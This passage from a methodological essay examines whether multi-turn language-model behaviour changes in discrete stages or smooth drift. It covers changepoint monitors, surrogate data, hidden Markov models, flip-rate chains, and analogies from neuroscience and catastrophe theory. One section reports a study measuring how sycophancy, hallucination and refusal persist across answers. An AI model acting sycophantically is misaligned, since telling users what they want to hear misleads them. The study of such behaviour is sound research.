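Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, applied changepoint detectors to long model interactions. In an initial experiment, the user revealed each of 48 arithmetic problems piece by piece. Keeping the model's own replies in the context, rather than only the user's messages, lowered final success from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout went from 96% to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance.

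The main experiment used dialogues of 100 turns. At every turn the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question about the current state. A program computed the exact answer. Şenol first measured each model's accuracy on single questions at different levels of difficulty, and used the results to set the difficulty of the dialogues. The difficulty stayed constant in some dialogues and changed at planned turns in others. Each model completed 30 dialogues twice, once with the full history in its context and once with a correct summary of the current state in place of the history.

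| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

In dialogues that stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the full history and 82–86% with the summary, so harder questions can't explain the fall. The cause is less clear, because the summary shortens the context, removes the model's earlier replies and corrects its mistakes at the same time.

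The averages that Şenol describes as a collapse could also come from a smooth decline. A curve that starts at 72.5% and falls a tenth of the remaining distance to 9% at every turn gives averages of 61%, 29% and 10% for the three periods, almost exactly the averages of the three models. But such a curve has three adjustable numbers, so it would almost certainly match three averages, and the match isn't evidence of smooth drift. The same averages could come from runs that each lose track suddenly and permanently, at different turns. Şenol's explanation, that a model adopts a wrong state and then reasons consistently from it, fits these sudden failures.

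Şenol tested five detectors: CUSUM, the closely related Page–Hinkley test, a weighted moving average (EWMA), and two machine-learning methods, DDM and ADWIN. Şenol applied them to the average of the last 20 turns for six measures of quality, including accuracy, agreement between repeated answers, and logical coherence. The thresholds were meant to allow false alarms in at most 5% of dialogues of constant difficulty. A detection counted if it came within 33 turns of a planned change.

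With the full history, this calibration mostly failed for accuracy, because accuracy also collapsed in the dialogues of constant difficulty. The decline began at turn 1, so there was no stable period to use as a baseline. The other measures detected at most 11% of the planned changes, and some moved in the wrong direction. For example, as GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

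The dialogues with a summary had no background collapse, but detection was still poor. CUSUM on accuracy found 6 of 18 planned changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A rule based on coherence found 11 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues where the difficulty didn't change. Detection failed partly because the detectors could not raise an alarm before turn 40, and some changes came at turn 34. The detectors needed 20 turns to fill the first window and then ignored the next 20 values. ADWIN never raised an alarm because of a programming error, but correcting it did not change the conclusions. A later version of CUSUM without the delay found 13 to 15 of the 18 changes per model, but its threshold came from GPT-4o-mini, and for Llama it gave false alarms in 3 of 12 dialogues.

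A calculation explains much of the difficulty. Suppose each answer is right or wrong, accuracy is p₀ before a change and p₁ after it, and a detector watches the average of the last W turns in m dialogues. Şenol showed that the smallest drop it can reliably detect is

(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / √(mW)

where z₁ depends on the rate of false alarms the operator will accept (1.64 for 5%) and z₂ on the desired chance of detection (0.84 for 80%). With p₀ at 80% and a window of 20 turns, the smallest detectable drop in one dialogue is 24 percentage points. That is for a single look. A monitor that checks at each of the 67 turns from 34 to 100 has to be stricter each time, which raises the figure to 38 points. Autocorrelation raises it further.

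In simulations of the actual detectors, a single dialogue gave an 80% chance of detection only for accuracy drops of about 50 points. The planned changes in difficulty had lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points. Pooling six dialogues reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. These figures depend on thresholds that Şenol set from 12 simulated runs without a change. If none of 12 such runs gives a false alarm, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 22%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 runs without a false alarm.

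Pooling works here because the planned changes came at the same turn in every dialogue. If each run switches at a different turn, pooling makes the switches look like a gradual ramp, as averaging does. Reducing the noise within each run is better, for example by using a continuous score or sampling several answers from the same context at every turn.

Telling a sudden switch from a steady decline is even harder than detecting a change. Suppose accuracy drops suddenly from 80% to 50% halfway through a 40-turn run, with each turn scored right or wrong. Even if the analyst knows where to look and only has to choose between a switch and a straight-line decline, the better-fitting description will be correct in about 70% of runs, compared with 50% for guessing. With 100 turns, this rises to about 80%. A single run can establish a switch from 90% to 20%, but for moderate changes, a report of stages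 in one transcript has little statistical support, however clear the boundary looks.

### A procedure with surrogate data

Surrogate data are artificial series built to have no stages but otherwise to resemble the real ones. They show how often a method finds stages anyway, and they take account of the search, the autocorrelation and the short length of the run together. Rudnick and Davis's random series are an example. For model interactions, a reasonable procedure would be:

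1. Before looking at the scores, choose the measure, its scale, the search method, the penalty and the shortest segment allowed.
2. Fit a straight line and a levelling curve to each run, and keep the better one. For yes-or-no scores, fit them to the log-odds.
3. Estimate the noise and its autocorrelation from differences between nearby turns, pooling runs of the same model if each is short.
4. Generate 999 artificial runs of the same length from the smooth curve and this noise.
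5. Apply the whole analysis to the real run and to every artificial one, including the fitting of smooth curves. In each case, record how much lower the cost of the best division into segments is than the cost of the best smooth curve.
6. Count the artificial runs in which segments do at least as well, relative to the curve, as they do in the real run. Add one to this count and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

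If 41 artificial runs match or beat the real one, the p-value is 0.042. If 100 real runs had no stages, about five would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, so 30 such p-values would be strong evidence that the scores change more abruptly than the smooth model allows. That result would not show that the stages come in a fixed order or that the change came from the AI model.

The result can depend on the choice of surrogates. Rudnick and Davis gave theirs the same frequency content as the real record. If the record contained a shift, the shift added to its slow fluctuations and therefore to those of the surrogates. The surrogates would then wander more than the noise alone would, which makes a real shift harder to recognise. Surrogates with independent noise make shifts too easy to find, since almost any real conversation will look more stage-like than they do. If two plausible kinds of surrogate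 give different results, the data don't show whether the stages are real.

A negative result also needs a check on power. The analyst can add a switch of known size at a random turn in each artificial run and see how often the procedure finds it. If it finds a 30-point drop in 90% of these runs, finding nothing in the real runs is good evidence that drops of this size are rare. If it finds the drop in only 20%, the real runs could easily contain many such drops that the analysis missed.

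## When does a hidden Markov model find states that are not there?

A changepoint search treats every segment as new, so it can't show that a run has returned to an earlier way of behaving. A hidden Markov model can, because it assumes that an unseen state switches among a few values, each with its own distribution of observations. The models come from speech recognition, and ecologists now use them to infer from an animal's movements whether it is resting, foraging or travelling. An analyst can do the same with the scores of a conversation, but the model will describe any run in terms of states, even one that has none.

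### How the model works

The basic version, which Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) set out in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, has three ingredients. With s for the unseen state and x for the observed score:

- start probabilities: πᵢ = P(s₁ = i)
- a transition matrix: Γᵢⱼ = P(sₜ₊₁ = j, given sₜ = i)
- an observation distribution for each state: fⱼ(x) = P(xₜ = x, given sₜ = j)

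In a hidden Markov model, the next state depends only on the present one, and the score at each turn depends only on the state at that turn. In an invented example, an AI model is either "holding" an instruction and complies on 90% of turns, or "lapsed" and complies on 20%. At each turn it has a 5% chance of switching to the other state.

To fit such a model, the analyst needs the probability of a whole run, summed over every path the unseen state could have taken. A 40-turn run with two states has about a trillion paths, but a running total makes the sum easy. If αₜ(j) is the probability of the scores up to turn t together with state j at turn t, then

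αₜ(j) = fⱼ(xₜ) × Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) Γᵢⱼ

and adding up α at the last turn gives the probability of the run.

The usual fitting method, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at the model's parameters. It uses that guess to calculate how likely each state is at every turn, taking into account the turns before and after. Then it re-estimates the parameters as weighted averages. A turn that is 70% likely to be "lapsed" counts as 0.7 of a turn in the new compliance rate for that state. Repeating the two steps never makes the data less probable under the model, but it can get stuck at a poor solution, so analysts run the method from many different starting guesses.

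The last step, decoding, finds the single most likely path through the states by replacing the sum in the recursion with a maximum. The result is a clean list of phases. In the example, suppose one breach interrupts a long compliant stretch. The model is 45 times more likely to have stayed in "holding" throughout than to have switched to "lapsed" and back. For two breaches in a row the ratio is 5.6, and for three the switch becomes more likely, so the decoded path includes a "lapsed" phase only when there are at least three breaches in a row. If the chance of switching were 30% instead of 5%, a single breach would be enough to produce one.

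How long the phases last can depend on what the analyst assumes about persistence. In *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking*, Ragu and Jonelagadda (2026) fitted two versions to emotion scores from 57 medical consultations. Phases lasted 3.04 utterances on average in the standard version and 9.66 in a "sticky" version, which favours staying in the same state. They judged the segmentations partly against labels from GPT-5.4. This comparison can show which version agrees better with GPT-5.4, but not whether the consultations have phases, because they had told GPT-5.4 to divide each conversation into coherent emotional phases.

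### What the analyst has already decided

The analyst usually chooses the number of states before fitting a hidden Markov model. An analyst who chooses three gets three sets of averages and a path that moves among them, even if the scores are noise around a steady slope. If each state's average is constant, the model has to approximate the slope with steps, as a changepoint search does.

Some analysts also use a left-to-right version, which forbids the state to go back:

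| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every decoded run will visit the states in the order 1, 2, 3, because the transition probabilities fixed at zero rule out any other order, so the order is not evidence of stages. To test it, the analyst has to allow every transition and check whether the fitted probabilities of backward transitions are close to zero.

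A less obvious assumption is that the chance of leaving a state is the same at every turn. If that chance is 5%, a state lasts 20 turns on average, but the most likely duration is one turn. Real stages whose durations cluster around a typical length would break this assumption, and the model may then need extra states to fit them.

### Why the usual criteria ask for too many states

The obvious way to choose k is to fit several models and compare them with a criterion that penalises complexity. The usual two, AIC and BIC, both start from −2 ln L, where L is the highest probability the model can give the data, and add a penalty for each adjustable number. This penalty is 2 for AIC and the logarithm of the number of observations for BIC, as in the changepoint search. Each criterion selects the model with the lowest total. Pohle and colleagues tested both on artificial animal tracks that always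 had exactly two states. In seven scenarios, they added a feature that the fitted models ignored. They created 100 datasets of 5,000 observations for each scenario and fitted models with two to five states. The table gives the percentage of datasets for which each criterion chose two states. The third criterion, ICL, also favours states whose observations overlap little.

| What the fitted model ignored | AIC | BIC | ICL |
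|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37 | 100 | 100 |
| A few extreme measurement errors | 0 | 30 | 58 |
| A state's scores have an unusual distribution | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Switching depends on the time of day | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| Individuals differ | 3 | 79 | 96 |
| One state has a typical duration | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Switching depends on the last two states | 0 | 2 | 92 |
| Scores wander within a state | 0 | 5 | 100 |

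BIC always chose the correct number of states when the model's assumptions held, but in six of the seven other scenarios it mostly chose too many. The criteria were working as intended, since a model with an extra state did fit better. For instance, two states can together describe one oddly shaped distribution. The extra state is useful for prediction, but it doesn't correspond to anything the simulated animal was doing.

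Conversations are likely to have several of these features at once, since messages resemble their neighbours, topics differ between runs, and a few replies are far longer than the rest. The last row is the closest to drift, because the average within each state moved slowly up and down. BIC chose three states in 95% of those datasets. Supplying as many observations as each dataset had would take 125 runs of 40 turns. With fewer, the criteria would have less power to detect such features and would probably add fewer states.

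ICL did best in most of these tests, but Pohle and colleagues show that it does much worse than BIC when the real states overlap, as resting and foraging do if the animal barely moves in either. Two real phases of a conversation could overlap in the same way. Pohle and colleagues doubt that any automatic rule will work, and recommend combining the criteria with checks of the model's errors and with knowledge of the subject.

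The textbook likelihood-ratio test can't settle the number of states either. It doubles the gain in log-likelihood from the extra parameters and compares the result with the chi-squared distribution. That comparison requires the extra parameters to have definite values when the simpler model is true. But a two-state model can describe a single state either with a second state that never occurs, whose average score could be anything, or with two identical states, in which case the chance of switching between them could be anything. Fitting the model can exploit this freedom to match noise, so the chi-squared distribution doesn't apply. The analyst can instead simulate runs from the fitted one-state model, refit both models to each run and see how large the gain usually is, as with other surrogate data.

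### Two apparent stages from one chain

Hidden states aren't needed to produce what look like an early and a late stage. Suppose a user keeps asking a model to reconsider its answer to the same question. At each turn, a right answer becomes wrong with probability 0.10, and a wrong answer becomes right with probability 0.05. Nothing else matters, and these numbers never change. If a is the accuracy over many runs,

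aₜ₊₁ = 0.90 aₜ + 0.05 (1 − aₜ)

Accuracy stops changing when the flow in one direction equals the flow in the other, which happens at 0.05 / (0.10 + 0.05), or one third. Starting from 90%,

aₜ = 1/3 + (0.9 − 1/3) × 0.85^(t−1)

| Turn | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 74% | 63% | 46% | 39% | 36% | 34% | 33% |

Accuracy falls by 27 points in the first four steps and by less than 3 in the last twenty. A reader could easily describe this curve as a collapse followed by a plateau.

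Single runs also appear to have stages. Right answers come in unbroken stretches that average 10 turns, and wrong answers in stretches that average 20. Fitting a hidden Markov model to these runs would produce two persistent states, one where the answer is always right and one where it is always wrong. These states only relabel the answers, so they don't explain why the answers are right or wrong.

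We can tell this chain from one with a real hidden state by checking whether turns before the last one help predict the next. In the plain chain, a right answer is followed by another right answer 90% of the time, whatever came before it. In the earlier example with the "holding" and "lapsed" states, well into a run, the next turn is compliant 83% of the time if the last two turns were both compliant. If the last turn was compliant but the one before was a breach, the figure is 51%, because the older breach is evidence that the model has lapsed. But lasting differences between runs can also make older turns informative, since an older mistake can be a sign of a hard question.

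*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) fitted a plain chain like this to real answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice maths questions and then repeated a prompt such as "Think again" for nine more turns. They estimated the two flip rates from 80% of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. With "Think again", the prediction for turn 10 was off by 0.38 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

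The second error isn't small, because Gemini's accuracy fell by only 10.6 points from the first turn to the worst one. The first error is smaller than the sampling error expected with about 600 test questions, so it partly reflects luck. A good match is also weaker evidence for the chain than it seems, because any change in accuracy equals the flips to right answers minus the flips to wrong ones. A chain with the observed average flip rates will therefore usually end near the observed accuracy, whether or not older answers affect the next one.

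The models also ran at a setting that makes their answers nearly deterministic. A flip rate of 10% would therefore be the share of questions that flipped, and wouldn't show that any particular question has a 10% chance of flipping. If some questions never flip and others flip constantly, the long-run accuracy He and colleagues calculate could be wrong even though the chain fits the first ten turns.

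Still, the study shows that one fixed rule can account for much of a decline that might otherwise look like a stage. The rule may also explain a rise. On a much harder exam, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained roughly 2 points, as a chain does when it starts below its long-run level. When the researchers repeated the question instead of challenging the answer, Gemini's accuracy moved by at most 2.8 points, so pressure from the user mattered more than the number of turns.

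### How far back does the history matter?

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) used two-state chains to measure whether hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persist from one answer to the next. They add the chance that a behaviour present in one answer recurs in the next to the chance that an absent behaviour stays absent. The sum is 1 if the previous answer makes no difference and 2 if the behaviour never changes. In the worked chain above, it is 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85.

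For three open models, the average was 1.31. Subtracting 1 gives the fraction of a difference that remains after each step, 0.31, so only about 3% of the original difference remains after three answers. This is much too little memory to keep a conversation in one stage for twenty turns.

Even that may be an overestimate, because the researchers had placed similar questions next to each other. If five dangerous requests come in a row, a model that judges each one separately will still refuse all five. They therefore ran a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the question fixed and varying whether the behaviour had appeared in the previous answer. The last column adds up the percentages they report.

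| Behaviour and dataset | Similar questions in sequence, three models | Same question, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.13 |

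The fixed-question results confirm that earlier answers matter, as the researchers say, but the effect on refusals is far smaller than in the main experiment. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the last one covers one model and a selected set of questions. Still, the simplest reading is that most of the apparent persistence of refusals came from the order of the questions. Shuffling the questions also removed most of the persistence, and the researchers attribute this to the loss of a coherent topic.

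They then asked whether older answers add anything. For k answers back, they computed

Δₖ = P(behaviour, given it appeared in all of the last k answers) − P(behaviour, given it appeared in the last k − 1 but not in the one before those)

The difference dropped sharply from k = 1 to k = 2 but was still positive at k = 2 and k = 3. A chain in which each answer depends only on the previous one therefore does not quite fit the data. A hidden state would produce this pattern, but so would a run of similar questions.

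With enough data, an analyst will nearly always find that older history matters, so the size of the effect is more informative than its significance. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, fitted chains to labels that people had given to every token of a model's answers. A faithful token was followed by a hallucinated one 0.4% of the time, and a hallucinated token by another 90.7% of the time. Remembering two, three or four tokens instead of one gave a statistically significant improvement at each step, but each raised the log-likelihood by less than 0.35%. (The likelihood-ratio test is valid here because the labels are visible.)

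The total log-likelihood depends mostly on the number of tokens, so a percentage of it is an odd scale for measuring improvement. A fairer scale is the gain from remembering one token, and the conclusion holds there too. By the published rates, remembering one token improves the log-likelihood by roughly 40,000 over having no memory, and going from one token to four adds 114.

But Itkin goes too far in writing that the chain "is the dynamics". People mark hallucinations as continuous spans, so some persistence from token to token comes from the labelling. The test also compares only how many recent tokens matter. If hallucinations became twice as likely to begin in the second half of an answer, a chain with fixed rates would be wrong, but adding memory might hardly improve the fit. The labels also describe tokens within single answers, so they can't be used to detect stages across the turns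 of a conversation.

### When the meaning of a measurement shifts

The text of a conversation can follow a simple Markov chain while the model's internal state changes gradually. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposing views on a choice between two options and let them argue for ten rounds. The researchers used conversations that began in disagreement and recorded after each round whether the copies agreed.

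A chain with two fixed switching rates predicted the share of agreeing pairs with an average error of 7.06 percentage points. Remembering two rounds reduced the error only to 6.26. Predicting the same share at every turn gave 12.22, but that is an easy rival to beat, because agreement starts at zero and has to rise if it changes at all. A smooth levelling curve would be no test either, since the chain's own prediction is one:

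share agreeing at turn t = π (1 − λᵗ)

where π is the long-run share and λ is the fraction of the remaining gap that survives each turn.

The researchers also looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates agreement from disagreement. When they fitted the direction separately at each turn, it changed systematically. Each turn's direction was most similar to those of its immediate neighbours, and the directions became more alike after the first few turns. This is the pattern that drift produces when it levels off, with no sign of a break. (Some of these directions may be imprecise, since a turn needed only five examples of each kind to be included.)

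If the direction that represents agreement rotates during a conversation, a score along the original direction can change even though the model agrees as much as before. Fitting a hidden Markov model to that score might then produce a new state. The researchers reduced this risk by fitting one direction to all turns together.

Even so, their internal score was too noisy to reveal stages in single conversations. It changed direction at 54–71% of turns, depending on the model and topic, compared with about 67% for a series of independent random numbers. Averages over many conversations were much more regular, but an average can't show how a single conversation changes.

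Their check for different kinds of conversation was better than most. A clustering program always divides data into groups, so they compared its result with results for 200 artificial datasets that had no groups. Most combinations of model and topic showed no evidence of more than one group. The rest, mostly from Gemma, had two groups, one in which internal agreement rose and one in which it stayed near its starting point. An analyst who pooled these two kinds of conversation could mistake them for two stages.

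### Four regimes of reasoning?

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) make the most direct claim for hidden regimes in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*. They recorded the activations of eight models after each sentence of written-out reasoning, then fitted one linear rule that predicts each activation from the previous one. The rule's errors formed several clusters, and AIC and BIC suggested four. The researchers then fitted a model that switches among four linear rules and interpreted the regimes as phases such as breaking a problem down or putting an answer together.

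On runs not used for fitting, the switching model explained 68% of the variation and the single linear rule explained 51%. When both models used the same 40 dimensions of the activations, they explained 74% and 58%. Testing on new runs is a strength of the study, but the result supports only the conclusion that a single linear rule is inadequate.

A hidden Markov model could find several states when the data follow a single nonlinear rule that never changes. Its linear rules, four for example, can together approximate the nonlinear one, just as several straight pieces can approximate any smooth curve. Carson and Reisizadeh motivate their regimes with the analogy of a particle that random forces push around a landscape with two valleys. The particle spends long periods in one valley and occasionally crosses to the other, but the equation for its motion is the same everywhere. In the terms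 used here, the particle has two attractors, and whether it also has two regimes depends on how coarsely one describes its motion.

The clusters could also come from the way the data were assembled. The researchers pooled eight models and several kinds of task, and a rule fitted to one model predicted other models' activations much less accurately. Some clusters might therefore separate models or tasks instead of phases of reasoning. The researchers also discarded all small steps before the analysis, which removes much of the evidence of gradual change. The data contain about 40,000 steps from 9,800 runs, or about four steps per run, so the average run is hardly long enough to contain four lasting phases.

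The researchers included a nonlinear alternative only in a separate experiment, where they inserted misinformation into the reasoning of two models over about 50 sentences. The models' belief in the false claim tended to end near 0 or near 1. A switching model with three regimes explained 72% and 69% of the variation in the activations. A small neural network with a memory explained 46–48% according to the table of results, or 57–58% according to the text. The switching model explained more by either figure, but one small network is a limited test of all smooth alternatives. A steadily changing log-odds would also produce the two peaks in belief, and the sharp shifts often followed prompts the researchers had inserted.

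### Steps or ramps in the brain

Neuroscientists have spent years on the same choice between discrete and continuous explanations for neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of monkeys' brains. Their conclusions changed when the continuous models improved. While a monkey makes a decision about what it sees, the average firing rate of many of these neurons ramps up or down. The standard explanation was that each neuron tracks evidence as it gradually accumulates, and the monkey decides when the evidence reaches a limit.

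A ramp in the average could also come from sudden steps at different times on different trials. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer and colleagues (2015) therefore compared two models of single trials, one in which an unseen firing rate drifts noisily towards a limit and one in which it jumps once. The stepping model was better for about three quarters of the neurons whose activity reflected the choice. The inferred steps also carried more information about the monkey's choice than the number of spikes did.

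Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) replied in a *Comment* that the result depended on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence, and that accumulation explained existing data better. Another objection concerned the ramping model that Latimer and colleagues had tested. A firing rate can't fall below zero, so a downward ramp has to flatten out. If the ramping model has no realistic floor, it fits the flat stretch poorly, and a stepping model fits better because it has a flat low state, whether or not the firing rate jumps.

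Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) improved both models in *Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking*. They first allowed for more realistic variation in the number of spikes, and stepping still described more neurons than ramping. They then gave the ramping model a minimum firing rate and a curve that flattens high rates, after which it described roughly as many neurons as the stepping model. For many of those neurons, however, the fitted ramp was so noisy that it resembled a series of jumps, and Zoltowski and colleagues concluded that the two categories may be less distinct than their names suggest.

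A later study of dopamine signals, *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, also found that about half of single trials looked like ramps and half like steps. The study still favoured slow ramps because of other evidence. One test varied the level that the signal had to cross, since a ramp crosses higher levels later while a step crosses every level at once. The study also cites work in which changing the assumed distribution of the observations reversed the conclusion about artificial data whose true form was known.

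More measurements per trial helped more than further analysis of single neurons. For *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded many LIP neurons at once. In a commentary, *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, Talluri and Nienborg (2024) compare this to watching a whole flock turn instead of one bird. The journal's editors judged that the study gave convincing evidence of gradual accumulation in the population as a whole in single trials.

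A single process can also include both gradual and abrupt change. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* describes a model in which evidence accumulates smoothly until it reaches a limit. At that point, all the recorded neurons switch to a different way of encoding the decision.

### Rivals worth beating

When studying conversations, the analyst should therefore test continuous explanations as carefully as discrete ones. Besides a straight line and a curve that levels off, the analyst should try a random walk with a floor and a ceiling, and a nonlinear rule that predicts each turn from the last. Every model should allow for noise and for similarity between neighbouring turns in the same way. Otherwise the hidden Markov model may fit best only because its states absorb variation that the other models had no way to describe.

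The comparison should use runs left out of the fitting. Leaving out scattered turns isn't enough, because each one can largely be predicted from the turns on either side. To describe conversations in general, it is better to leave out whole topics. Each candidate then predicts every turn of a new run from the earlier turns only, and its score is the sum of the log probabilities it gave to what happened. With hidden Markov models, it is easy to use later turns by mistake, because the standard calculation of the state at turn t includes them.

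Suppose a two-state model predicts 64 new runs better than the best continuous model does, by an average of 2 points of log-probability per run. If the advantage varies between runs with a standard deviation of 8, the standard error is 1, so the evidence for the two-state model is only moderate. Treating all 2,560 turns as independent could make the same result look far stronger. The analyst should also simulate runs from both fitted models and check that the comparison identifies which model produced them, because it may fail to do so with 40 noisy turns per run.

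The continuous model can also fit better when the change is abrupt. If its fitted curve falls from 90 to 20 within a single turn, it describes a jump, much as the noisiest ramps in LIP did. It is also useful to test a mixed model, in which a score drifts until it reaches a limit and then follows a different rule. For example, an agent might gradually lose track of its files and then start working from a false belief that it never corrects. Comparing only pure drift and pure switching would force that run into one category or the other.

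## Which experiments can show that a change of regime is real?

A very fast smooth change and a true switch can produce the same series of scores, so comparing statistical models of finished transcripts may never show which one occurred. An experimenter can tell them apart by stopping the cause halfway through the change. If the change is smooth, the behaviour will stay halfway, but a switch that has begun will run to completion.

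In 1992 the psychologists Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar applied a list of such differences to Piaget's stages. The list comes from catastrophe theory, which describes how smooth changes in a cause can have abrupt effects. Most of these differences are easier to test for in a language model than in a child, but one is harder because the model processes the whole history again at every turn.

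### The cusp model

Van der Maas explains the theory in the Santa Fe Institute's *Transitions in complex systems*. In the cusp, its simplest model with sudden jumps, behaviour is a number x that moves like a ball rolling downhill in a landscape of height

V(x) = ¼x⁴ − ½bx² − ax

The ball comes to rest where the ground is level, which means that

x³ − bx − a = 0

The cause a pushes the behaviour up or down, and b determines whether the landscape can have two valleys. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, applied the model to the task with the glasses of liquid. They saw the task as a conflict between a child's cognitive capacity and the misleading look of the glasses. In a conflict like this, a is roughly the difference between the two forces and b is their combined strength.

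Two stable states exist when 27a² is less than 4b³. With b = 3 the right-hand side is 108, so a has to lie between −2 and 2.

| a | Lower stable state | Unstable point between them | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | none | none |
| −1 | −1.88 | 0.35 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| 3 | none | none | 2.10 |

As a rises slowly from −3 to 2, the behaviour rises gradually from −2.10 to −1. The lower valley then disappears, and the ball rolls to 2. If a then falls again, the ball stays in the upper valley until a reaches −2, where it drops from 1 to −2. Between a = −2 and a = 2, the behaviour depends on where the ball was before as well as on a. But with b = −3, there is only one valley, and x rises smoothly from −0.82 to 0.82 as a goes from −3 to 3.

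The equation never changes, even at the jump. A language model with fixed weights could therefore behave like this too.

### Eight signs of a transition

Robert Gilmore derived eight signs for recognising such a system when its equations are unknown. Two of them are bimodality, where the scores have two separate peaks, and hysteresis, where the jump happens at a different value of the cause when the cause is rising than when it is falling.

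| Sign | In the cusp with b = 3 | Can fast smooth change produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | From −1 to 2 as a passes 2 | Yes |
| Bimodality | Peaks near −1.7 and 1.7 when a is near 0 | Yes, if few scores come from the brief middle |
| Inaccessible region | No score between −1 and 1 is stable | No, but a nearly empty middle looks the same |
| Hysteresis | Up at a = 2, down at a = −2 | Yes, if the response lags behind the cause |
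| Divergence | With a = 0, one state splits into two as b rises above 0 | Not from speed alone |
| Rising variance | Five times higher at a = 1.9 than at a = 0 | Yes, if the cause itself fluctuates |
| Greater sensitivity | A small push has five times the effect at a = 1.9 | Yes, where the curve is steep |
| Slower recovery | A disturbance fades a fifth as fast at a = 1.9 | Not from speed alone |

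The last three signs have the same cause. Near a resting point, a small disturbance fades at a rate of 3x² − b. In the lower valley, the rate is 6 at a = 0 but only about 1.2 at a = 1.9, because the valley gets shallower before it disappears. If the random jolts stay the same size, the variance is inversely proportional to this rate.

Researchers in ecology and climate science use these three as early warnings, but they are less reliable than the table suggests. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) points out that they also appear at some transitions without a jump, and may not appear before a jump caused by one large random shock. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) describes a selection problem. A system can collapse by chance after an unusually long excursion from its resting point, and the excursion raises the variance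 just before the collapse. Anyone who looks only at runs that collapsed will therefore find some false warnings, so the runs that didn't collapse need the same analysis.

Van der Maas and Molenaar regarded jumps and bimodality as necessary but not sufficient for showing a real change of regime, and they thought that only models like the cusp produce hysteresis and divergence. Hysteresis turned out to be weaker evidence than they thought.

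### Children and networks at the balance scale

Van der Maas and Molenaar looked for jumps by putting a computer in each of four school classes, where 101 children took a conservation test up to 11 times in seven months. Of the 31 children who used both conserving and non-conserving strategies during the study, 24 improved sharply between two sessions about three weeks apart. They accept that a fast but smooth change could look the same at this spacing, but one child switched during a pause of about 30 seconds.

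The researchers tested for hysteresis by rolling a ball of clay into a sausage 10, 20, 40 and then 80 cm long, folding it back through the same lengths, and asking children at each step whether it weighed the same as another ball. One child said the ball was heavier until the sausage reached 40 cm, then said the sausage was heavier until it was back to 10 cm. But the 65 children produced only 11 cases of hysteresis or a single jump, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

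A larger test used a balance scale, where children see weights at various distances from the pivot and predict which side will go down. Many younger children consider only the weights (Rule I). Later they also consider the distances, at first only when the weights are equal (Rule II). Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, tested 314 children aged 6 to 10, and then another 302 with an adapted version. They looked for five of the signs and found bimodality, an inaccessible region, sudden jumps and hysteresis, but not divergence. They had expected a sharper split between low and high scores with five weights on each side than with one, but the scores were distributed in much the same way. They concluded that four signs out of five strongly support a discontinuous transition.

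The counts for hysteresis are less impressive. *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) reports them alongside results from a simulated neural network. In this part of the test, the weights were equal while the difference in distance grew over five steps and then shrank. A control test kept the distances fixed and varied the shade of the weights.

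| Pattern of answers | Children | Children, control test | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Change to Rule II and no return | 8.3% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Change and return at the same distance | 3.5% | 0% | 5.5% |

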